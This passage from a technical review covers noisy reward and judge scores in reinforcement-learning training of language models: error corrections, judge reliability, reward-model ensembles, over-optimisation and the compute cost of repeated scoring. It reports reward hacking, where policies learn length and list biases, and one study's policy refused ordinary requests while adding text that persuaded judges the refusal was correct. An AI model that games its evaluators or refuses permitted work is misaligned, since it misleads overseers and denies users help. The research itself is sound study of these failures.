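corrected score = (score − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

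where FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the denominator is Youden's index again. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. Correct responses pass 80% of the time, so their corrected scores average exactly 1, and those of incorrect responses average 0.

If the error rates are the same for every response, the backward correction changes at most the size of the update. Subtracting a baseline removes the FP term and leaves the ordinary advantage divided by 0.7. The expected uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction, so the correction has the same effect as a 43% higher learning rate, and it enlarges the noise by the same factor. In GRPO it has no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the constant. Cai and colleagues derive this cancellation and therefore replace the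 group's standard deviation with a fixed or slowly changing scale.

Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It multiplies ∇ log π by FN (+0.2 in the example) when a response passes and by FN − 1 (−0.8) when it fails. The multiplier averages zero for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones. On average, training therefore directly lowers only the probability of incorrect responses, which raises the probability of correct ones.

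These multipliers equal the score minus a constant baseline of 1 − FN, so here too the expected direction of the update was already right. In practice, the forward correction differs from GRPO when all responses to a prompt get the same score. If they all fail, GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction makes each of them less likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random fraction of the rejected responses. Suppose the checker passes 120 of 400 responses, and the program sends 10% of the 280 rejected responses, or 28, to the second model. If the model overturns three of those rejections, there are probably about 30 false negatives in total. The checker has then missed 30 of 150 correct responses, a rate of 20%. Four overturned rejections would raise the estimate to 25%, and two would lower it to 14%,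 so the program averages the estimates over many updates. The method assumes that every response the checker passes is correct, and it overestimates the rate if the second model accepts too many responses.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the errors came from a real rule-based checker. In the third column, the program changed a score from 0 to 1 when the second model overturned a rejection.

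| Policy | Rule-based checker alone | With overturned rejections | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker for all four policies. But it also drops GRPO's group mean and standard deviation, so the gain might not come from knowing the error rate.

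Tests with wrong error rates support the same conclusion. Cai and colleagues corrupted the scores with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, then ran the corrections with assumed false-positive rates from 0% to 20% and false-negative rates from 10% to 30%. The forward correction performed about equally well throughout, as expected if the rate only sets a constant baseline. The backward correction still worked when the assumed rates were too low, but got worse as they became too high. An overestimate shrinks the denominator and so inflates every advantage, without limit as the two assumed rates approach a total of 100%.

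In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for answers in other formats, and the false-positive rate was 20% for both groups. The flips depended on the text of the response, so checking an identical response again would have repeated the error. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. The failure of uncorrected training is surprising because Youden's index was positive for both groups, and Rad and colleagues found that policies still improved under such noise.

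Knowing a checker's error rates should matter most when they differ between kinds of prompt. Suppose a checker has a false positive rate of 20% on all prompts, and a false negative rate of 5% on algebra and 45% on geometry. Youden's index is then 0.75 for algebra and 0.35 for geometry, so the plain gradient gives geometry less than half the weight it should have. Dividing each subject's scores by its index would restore the balance, but would also almost triple the noise in geometry.

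Both corrections assume that, among equally correct responses, the checker's errors don't depend on how the response is written. If a confident opening makes an incorrect answer more likely to pass, the expected update contains an extra term, the covariance between the checker's errors and ∇ log π, which pushes the policy towards confident openings. Neither correction removes this term. In such cases, Cai and colleagues recommend making the checker harder to fool or modelling how its reliability varies between responses.

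## The case that the harmful error does not average out

Repeated scoring, larger batches and better advantage formulas do not remove persistent errors that follow a pattern the policy can learn. On this view, scoring each response many times only makes the policy optimize for the wrong target more precisely, and the compute should go into a better scorer.

### A judge that overrates long answers

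Suppose a judge scores every long answer one point too high, and its scores for the same answer vary between calls with a standard deviation of 2. A developer compares a long answer with a short one and keeps the one with the higher average score. The table shows how often the developer keeps the long one.

| Calls per response | Equally good | Short one better by half a point | Short one better by two points |
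|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 57% | 36% |
| 4 | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| 16 | 92% | 76% | 8% |

The overrating is one point in every row, while the noise in each average shrinks from 2 points to half a point. Averaging helps in the last column, where the difference in quality is larger than the overrating. In the middle column, averaging makes the judge choose the worse response more often.

The same thing happens in GRPO. In a large group of equally good responses, half of them long, the long ones get an average advantage of 0.24 with one judge call per response, 0.45 with four and 0.71 with sixteen. If GRPO didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, their average advantage would be half a point regardless of the number of calls, and averaging would only make the advantages less noisy.

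A fixed bonus for long responses stops mattering once every response is long, because subtracting the group mean cancels it. A judge that adds a point for every extra 200 words is worse, because a longer response can always score higher.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Over-optimisation means that the training score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human labels. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

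They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score changed by about

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

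Random error alone can't easily explain the decline. If the error is independent and Gaussian, as in the earlier calculation for rejection sampling, a response's expected advantage in quality equals its advantage in score times the reliability of the scores. Reliability is never negative, so choosing higher-scoring responses cannot lower expected quality, though it can waste effort. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline in their curves must come from another kind of error or from noise with an unusual distribution. They mainly suspect that reward models extrapolate badly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

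Their experiment also had essentially no call noise, because the gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better, and the small models were ordinary reward models.

DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias may not be enough.

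### Averaging several reward models

Calling a reward model again on the same response returns the same score, so developers who want to average must train several models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

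The invented scores below show how these differ. The last column subtracts half the variance.

| Response | Deserved score | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models correct | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| One model much too generous | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 11 | 6.2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| One model much too harsh | 9 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 3 | 7.8 | 3 | 4.9 |
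| All models too generous | 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

The mean reduces one model's six-point error to 1.2 points, but a policy can still gain reward from it. The minimum and the penalty both remove that gain, but they also lower the score of the excellent response in the third row. None of the three methods helps with the last row.

A variance penalty is useful only if the variance comes from different models. The spread between repeated calls to one judge shows how hard a response is to score consistently. If the judge overrates a response by the same amount every time, that spread may be zero.

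Coste and colleagues also used a gold reward model, and in some tests they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the penalty prevented over-optimisation with both clean and noisy labels, while the mean prevented it only with clean labels. The ensembles raised the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty also needed a small penalty on drift from the starting policy to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

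In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it matters how early the reward models in an ensemble diverge. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each into five reward models. These were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Models from the same pretraining run shared more of their errors.

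On a summarisation task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. These comparisons were judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data, which may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also favoured the ensembles, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's did.

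Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best way to combine scores, or close to it, and that the minimum was inferior. One possible reason their results differ from those of Coste and colleagues is that Eisenstein's best-of-n tests used at most 64 responses. A cautious method such as taking the minimum may help only when the search for high scores is much more intensive.

Even the more varied ensembles kept some errors. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in a chat assistant's preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after training on the ensemble's mean reward. In one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Every model in the ensemble gave these changes higher rewards. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy towards responses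 unlike any in the data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Ensembles also need extra memory and computation, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate uncertainty with a lighter method. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights, the numbers that define each network, into one model that takes no longer to run than any of the originals. This works because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay similar enough to average, so *WARM* depends on the shared pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found to limit diversity. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested *WARM* and two other reward models designed to resist exploitation. A bias still grew during training with each, because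 all three scored biased responses higher.

### How far a reward model can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a Gaussian distribution, they prove that

gain in quality ≤ σ √( 2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

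where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Letting the policy move further helps until K reaches the logarithm, after which the data sets the limit. That limit rises very slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 21%.

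In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Noisy labels do not change the upper bound, but they reduce the guaranteed gain by a constant factor. Scoring a response again with the finished reward model adds no information about preferences, so it cannot raise the upper bound.

### Judges that reason before scoring

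Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a controlled test with judges instead of reward models. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some immediately and others after writing out their reasoning. They then used each of these smaller judges to train policies with GRPO, and had the gold-standard judge evaluate the policies on 1,000 new prompts.

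The reward was the judge's expected score, computed from the probability it gave to each number. If the judge gave 7 a probability of 40% and 8 a probability of 60%, the reward was 7.6. For a judge that answers immediately, this is roughly the average score over infinitely many calls. The training therefore shows what happens when call noise is almost zero.

All the policies trained this way over-optimised. Most reached the highest possible score from their training judge while their gold-standard score fell. With larger judges, the gold-standard score peaked higher and fell later. The table compares several judges and gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely two sets of ratings match (100 is perfect).

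| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policy's gold-standard score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, immediate score, with a rubric written by the gold standard | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold standard, then refined | 85.9 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold standard, then refined | 89.3 | Rose |

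The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to over-optimisation, and two 4-billion-parameter judges whose agreement differed by less than a point had opposite results. Agreement on a fixed set of responses is weak evidence of how well a judge will score responses that a policy finds by searching for high scores. The reasoning judges still had some call noise, because their written reasoning varied between calls, yet policies trained with them did better by the gold standard.

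But these policies had not become more helpful. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy refused an ordinary request and added text to persuade a judge that refusing was correct. Rewriting the gold-standard judge's instructions to catch the trick did not work. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90% of the time. Training with the better judges had led the policy to exploit errors in the gold standard itself. Because GPT-4.1 and the gold-standard judge are both OpenAI models, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

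Running the reasoning judges took as many machines as training the policy. In this case, that compute produced a judge that more closely matched a flawed scorer.

### Which judges train better policies

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for properties of a judge that predict successful training. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions, using judges that checked each response against a list of criteria. Some judges marked each criterion true or false, and others rated it from 0 to 10.

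With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but led to the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a weaker 3-billion-parameter judge, ratings led to the better policy in only three of eight. Across both judges, ratings produced fewer tied responses in every setting and were more consistent across repeated calls in seven of eight. Checking all the criteria in one call instead of separately generally made the judge less accurate, increased ties and led to worse policies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training success is more closely related to how finely and stably a judge distinguishes between responses than to how accurate it is.

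This somewhat supports repeated scoring, because averaging several verdicts also breaks ties and steadies the score. But the evidence is limited, since many of the differences between policies are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The grader, GPT-OSS-120B, is also a larger relative of one of the judges, so finer scores may have helped the policies match preferences that the two models share.

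A judge's overall correlation with reference scores can also overstate how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts, but did not train any policies. The overall correlation was 0.47, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses achieved 21% of the possible improvement over picking at random. Much of the overall correlation came from differences in average response quality between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group mean.

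### What different judges can correct

Advocates of averaging can reply that much persistent error is specific to one judge or one prompt wording. Averaging over several judges or wordings therefore removes some of the error that remains when the same call is repeated. Suppose each judge has a persistent error variance of 1, a fifth of which is common to all the judges, and a variance of 4 between repeated calls. The table compares three ways to make 16 calls.

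| Calls | Shared persistent error | Other persistent error | Call noise | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, 16 calls | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Four judges, four calls each | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 16 judges, one call each | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Using different judges reduces call noise as much as repeating one judge, so there is no reason to repeat a judge when others are equally good and cost the same.

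Asking a different question can help as well. Landesberg's judge gave the same score to 60% of the pairs in one test. When it compared the two responses directly, ties fell to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement instead of 21%. The judge ran at temperature 0, so repeating the original question would probably have broken few of those ties. (Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad response, which makes both percentages look better.)

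The error that judges share limits how much averaging can help. If the errors of m equally accurate judges have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By this formula, no number of such judges would be equivalent to more than about 4.8.

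Choosing the best judges may increase the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a different kind of judge that is cheaper and faster.

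An average correlation may also understate the danger during training, because the policy moves towards whichever responses the judges overrate together. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models disagreed more as training went on, which gave averaging more errors to cancel, but the policy still learned the formats that every model overrated.

Call noise and persistent error can both limit the same training run. According to Gao and colleagues, independent error lowers α, the initial rate of improvement, while bad extrapolation mostly determines β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.0, with about 150 responses per prompt. If cleaner scores raised α by a fifth and left β unchanged, the peak gain would be 1.44. But β may not stay the same, because cleaner scores also select more strongly for the bias, as in the length example. A developer who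 stops training well before the peak is less affected by this stronger selection and benefits more from removing noise.

Repeated calls also help measure persistent error. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. Such a set could include pairs of responses of different lengths that experts consider equally good. For the judge at the start of this section, scoring 25 such pairs 16 times each would reduce the call noise in the estimated length bias to about 0.14 points, low enough to easily detect a bias of one point.

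## How much of a judge's error changes from one call to the next

Averaging a judge's repeated scores of the same response reduces only call noise, the part of the error that changes from one call to the next. Repeated scoring therefore helps more when call noise is a larger share of the judge's error. The four positions rest on different guesses about that share. A developer can measure call noise by repeating the call, but finding its share of the total error also requires knowing what score each response deserved.

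### Sixteen scores for every response

Patel and colleagues made the measurement closest to real training. They took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of user requests, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each. The judge from their training runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then scored each response 16 times on a scale of 1 to 10, at temperature 1.

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures how well the 16 calls agreed on the order of the eight responses. Each call ranks the responses from 1 to 8, and a response's total is the sum of its 16 ranks. The totals are 16, 32, 48 and so on up to 128 if the calls agree perfectly, and all lie near 72 if the calls rank at random. W is the variance of the actual totals divided by their variance under perfect agreement, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 1/16 for random rankings.

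The median W over the 1,000 prompts was 0.614. For N calls, W converts directly into the average rank correlation between two calls:

average correlation = (N × W − 1) / (N − 1) = (16 × 0.614 − 1) / 15 ≈ 0.59

This correlation also estimates the reliability of a single call, meaning the share of its variance that other calls reproduce. The remaining 0.41 is call noise. Averaging k calls divides the noise share by k, which gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

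reliability of k calls = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where r is the reliability of one call. With r at 0.59, six calls give a reliability of just under 0.90 and seven give 0.91. Some prompts need far more, because the distribution of W has a long lower tail. At a W of 0.3, the correlation between calls is 0.25, and a reliability of 0.9 takes 27 calls.

All of this describes agreement with the judge's long-run average, which may be wrong. If call noise is unrelated to true quality, averaging calls raises the judge's correlation with true quality in proportion to the square root of its reliability. The table assumes a correlation of 0.40 between a single call's score and true quality.

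| Calls averaged | Reliability | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Patel and colleagues also report standard deviations of up to about 4.5 points between repeated scores of one response. That is about the maximum on a ten-point scale, since a judge that gives a 1 half the time and a 10 the other half has a standard deviation of exactly 4.5. Other responses had an excess kurtosis (a measure of how much outliers dominate) near 10, roughly what fifteen identical scores and one stray score produce. A median of several calls would handle the stray score well, but it would jump between the extremes for the evenly split response. The standard deviation and kurtosis figures are both the highest among 8,000 responses, so they don't describe a typical response.

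### Reliability also depends on the responses

A low W can mean that the judge is noisy or that the eight responses are about equally good. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much differences in response quality can affect a related statistic, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank responses consistently. When Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-item checklists, the statistic was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free answer key. In a simulation with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the statistic from 0.01 to 0.68.

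The measurements in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) have the same problem. Two OpenAI judges scored a pair of responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per response. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, and 45% of the pooled score variance was noise between calls. But the standard deviation between repeated scores was only 0.6 points. Noise was a large share of the variance because the responses were all good by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. If their quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have been 8% of the variance.

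*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores from 12 judge models also crowded near the top of the scale and changed between runs. When scores are close together, even a little noise can change the ranking.

Yagubyan's reliability figures also include differences between questions, which GRPO ignores, so they probably overstate how well these judges would rank the responses in a group. W avoids this problem because it compares only responses to the same prompt. W will still change during training. If a policy's responses become more alike, the judge's reliability falls even though the judge hasn't changed.

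### Comparing repeated verdicts with human labels

Tests with human labels show how much of the disagreement between calls is error that averaging can remove. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open judges three times each on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

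| Judge | Agreement between runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The majority vote removes only 6% to 8% of each judge's error rate. Llama is by far the least consistent judge, but it gains no more than DeepSeek. Llama's accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and voting helps little when the answers are nearly random. More votes would help a little, but they cannot correct the mistakes in the human labels.

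Agreement was lower on MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie. Alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even the most consistent judge, Qwen3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time.

Lail and Markham measured a gain on RewardBench 2 that looks much larger, with eight calls cutting GPT-5.4's error rate by about a third. But without the effect of breaking ties, the reduction could be as small as a tenth, which is close to the result for SummaC.

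In the largest of these measurements, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. Two calls were enough for a reliability of 0.8. On three of the four sets of English essays, however, the judges' averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human. Sunkavalli concludes that repeated calls make a score more precise but leave it biased.

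Judges differed most in harshness, with average scores for Portuguese essays up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Repeating calls would not reduce this difference. In GRPO, it cancels out if the same judge scores the whole group, but not if different judges score different responses in the group.

### Repeating a call and rewording a response

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* describes a way to detect some persistent error without human labels. Zheng and colleagues started with 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people, at three levels of quality. They made 55 versions of each plan that changed only the presentation, for example by paraphrasing it or discussing the travellers in a different order. To keep the content the same, they used a structured record of each plan's facts to guide the rewriting. Since all versions of a plan deserve the same score, any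 difference between their scores is error. Three judges scored every version, and scored each original plan five times, all at temperature 0.

For medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers, the average variance was 1.10 across versions and 0.42 across identical repeats. It is tempting to treat these as separate sources of error and add them up. But each judge scored each version only once, as the count of 60 inputs per plan (55 versions and five repeats) implies. The 1.10 therefore already includes call noise. Assuming that call noise is about the same for the versions as for the original, presentation alone contributes

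1.10 − 0.42 = 0.68

Averaging k identical calls leaves a variance of 0.68 + 0.42/k, which is 0.79 for four calls and 0.71 for sixteen. More calls cannot reduce it below 0.68, a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the ten-point scale. This floor underestimates the persistent error because it omits errors shared by all versions of a plan. For example, a judge that treats an invented hotel as real may overrate all 55 versions equally.

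The pooled figures hide large differences between the judges. The table averages each judge's variances for medium- and high-quality plans with eight travellers.

| Judge | Across versions | Across identical repeats | Left by unlimited repeats | Share that repeats remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.57 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 71% |

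(The repeat variances in the table average 0.37 instead of 0.42, probably because the pooled figure weights the plans differently.)

Repeated scoring would therefore help with DeepSeek but not with Gemini, although the two judges have similar total variance. The exact shares are uncertain because each row is based on only ten plans with five repeats each. For medium-quality plans with five travellers, DeepSeek's variance was 1.77 across repeats and 1.46 across versions. The variance across versions includes call noise, so it should be at least as large as the variance across repeats. The discrepancy is due to sampling error, unless the original plans happened to be harder to score than their rewordings.

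Some changes in presentation affect a judge's scores much more than others. Across all three judges and quality levels, the variance in scores on plans for eight travellers was 0.34 for identical repeats and 0.52 for versions that differed only in details such as spacing and bullet style. It was 0.93 for versions that explained trade-offs with the effect before the cause instead of after it. On one plan for three travellers, changing which traveller came first raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5.

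In training, each response has one fixed wording, so error due to wording is persistent error. The policy can also learn to exploit this error, because it chooses the wording. A developer could have another model rewrite each response several ways and average the scores of the rewrites. Scoring four rewrites once each would reduce the variance from 1.10 to about 0.28, compared with 0.79 for scoring the original response four times. But rewriting takes extra compute and may change the content. It would also hide real differences in clarity, which matter if the developer wants the policy to write well.

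### Judging at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge choose the most probable word at every step, so identical calls should give identical scores. In this experiment, Gemini's repeated scores were identical, but DeepSeek's had a standard deviation of almost a full point.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers process many requests together, and the mix of requests can change that order. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the judge writes, and everything it writes afterwards may change too. Yagubyan suggested this kind of explanation for inconsistent verdicts at temperature 0 but did not test it.

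Yagubyan also asked the judges which of two responses was better and recorded how often a verdict differed from the majority. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining disagreement is not all call noise, because the program randomised the order of the two responses between trials. A deterministic judge that always preferred the first response would change its choice about half the time. One question reached a rate of 50% at temperature 0, which fits this explanation as well as it fits rounding.

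Even when temperature 0 removes the variation between calls, the error remains. Gemini had the highest variance of the three judges across rewordings but none across repeated calls, so a developer who checked it only by repeating calls would conclude that it was the best.

Temperature 0 also discards information. Suppose a judge would give one response a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and another response a 7 or 6 with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The expected scores are 7.85 and 6.55, but at temperature 0 both responses get a 7. Averaging several sampled scores would recover the difference. The results on SummaC are consistent with this. At temperature 0, the judges were 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than a majority of three sampled runs. They were also slightly less accurate than a single sampled run, but by no more than the usual variation between runs.

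### A design that would settle the question for one judge

A developer can measure the mix of errors by varying each possible source separately. The responses should come from the policy itself, for example eight responses to each of 50 prompts. If three judges score every response under three wordings of the instructions, three times each, that makes 27 scores per response and 10,800 in total. The analysis first subtracts each group's mean score, as GRPO does, separately for each judge and wording. It then separates the remaining variance:

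1. The variance between identical calls is call noise.
2. The variance between a judge's average scores under different wordings shows how much the instructions matter. Each average still contains a third of the call noise, which the developer has to subtract. If call noise is 0.9 and the averages have a variance of 0.5, the wording contributes only 0.2.
3. The variance between judges, after subtracting what remains of the first two, is error that a panel of judges can reduce.
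4. The difference between the average of all 27 scores and expert labels is error that the judges share. Experts disagree too, so at least two should label each response independently, which makes it possible to estimate the noise in their labels and subtract it.

Experts need to label only a subset of the responses, which limits the most expensive part of the work. Adding reworded versions of some responses would also show how much the judge's score depends on presentation.

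Sunkavalli's audit has nearly all of these parts, including reworded rubrics, human scores and a comparison at temperature 0. But many students wrote the essays, and the sample deliberately covered the full range of human scores. Eight responses from one policy would usually differ less, so the same judges would rank them less reliably.

A developer who can't run the full design can start by scoring 400 responses twice. If the noise is roughly Gaussian, these 800 calls are enough to estimate its variance with a standard error of about 7%. If the noise is small compared with the spread within groups, repeated scoring will help little and the developer can stop there. If it is large, averaging will make the scores steadier, but the developer needs the expert labels to measure how much closer to the truth they get. If the judge always gives identical scores on repeated calls, the second call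 adds no information, and Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instructions instead.

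## Whether a second score is worth more than a second response at equal cost

How many times a developer should call a judge on each response depends on both how noisy the judge is and how much compute each call takes. Even a very noisy judge may be worth calling only once per response if each call takes a lot of compute, because the same compute could generate and score new responses. For a policy gradient, a short formula combines these two quantities.

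### The best number of scores

The formula uses four quantities:

- V is the variance that one response contributes to the update when its score has no call noise.
- W is the variance that call noise adds when the judge scores the response once.
- g is the compute needed to generate a response and train on it.
- j is the compute needed for one score.

A response with k scores costs g + kj, so a budget of C covers C/(g + kj) responses. Putting this number into the earlier formula for the variance of an update gives

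variance of the update = (V + W/k)(g + kj) / C

Multiplying out the brackets gives Vg + Wj + Vjk + Wg/k. The first two terms don't depend on k. The third rises with k, because scores use up compute that could have gone to responses, and the fourth falls, because averaging reduces the noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k* = √(Wg / (Vj))

The number of scores per response, k, must be a whole number. At a fixed budget, going from k to k + 1 scores lowers the variance only if Wg/(Vj) is greater than k(k + 1). This ratio must therefore be above 2 to justify a second score, above 6 for a third and above 12 for a fourth.

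The table shows how much compute it takes to reach a given precision, relative to scoring each response once.

| Scores per response | W = V, j = g | W = V, j = g/9 | W = 4V, j = g/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 2.53 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 4.52 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

When scoring a response once takes as much compute as generating it and the two variances are equal, scoring once is best. If a score takes a ninth as much compute as a response, three scores per response save 20% of the total compute. With a noisier judge and scores that take a quarter as much compute as a response, four scores save 36%. In both cases, the second score alone provides most of the saving.

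Scoring each response too many times can cancel the savings from the first few repeats. Reaching a given variance with k*² scores per response takes exactly as much compute as with one, so sixteen scores save nothing in the last column. Even if scoring took no compute, repeated scoring could save at most a fraction W/(V + W) of the total, which is half when the two variances are equal.

### A rule from survey statistics

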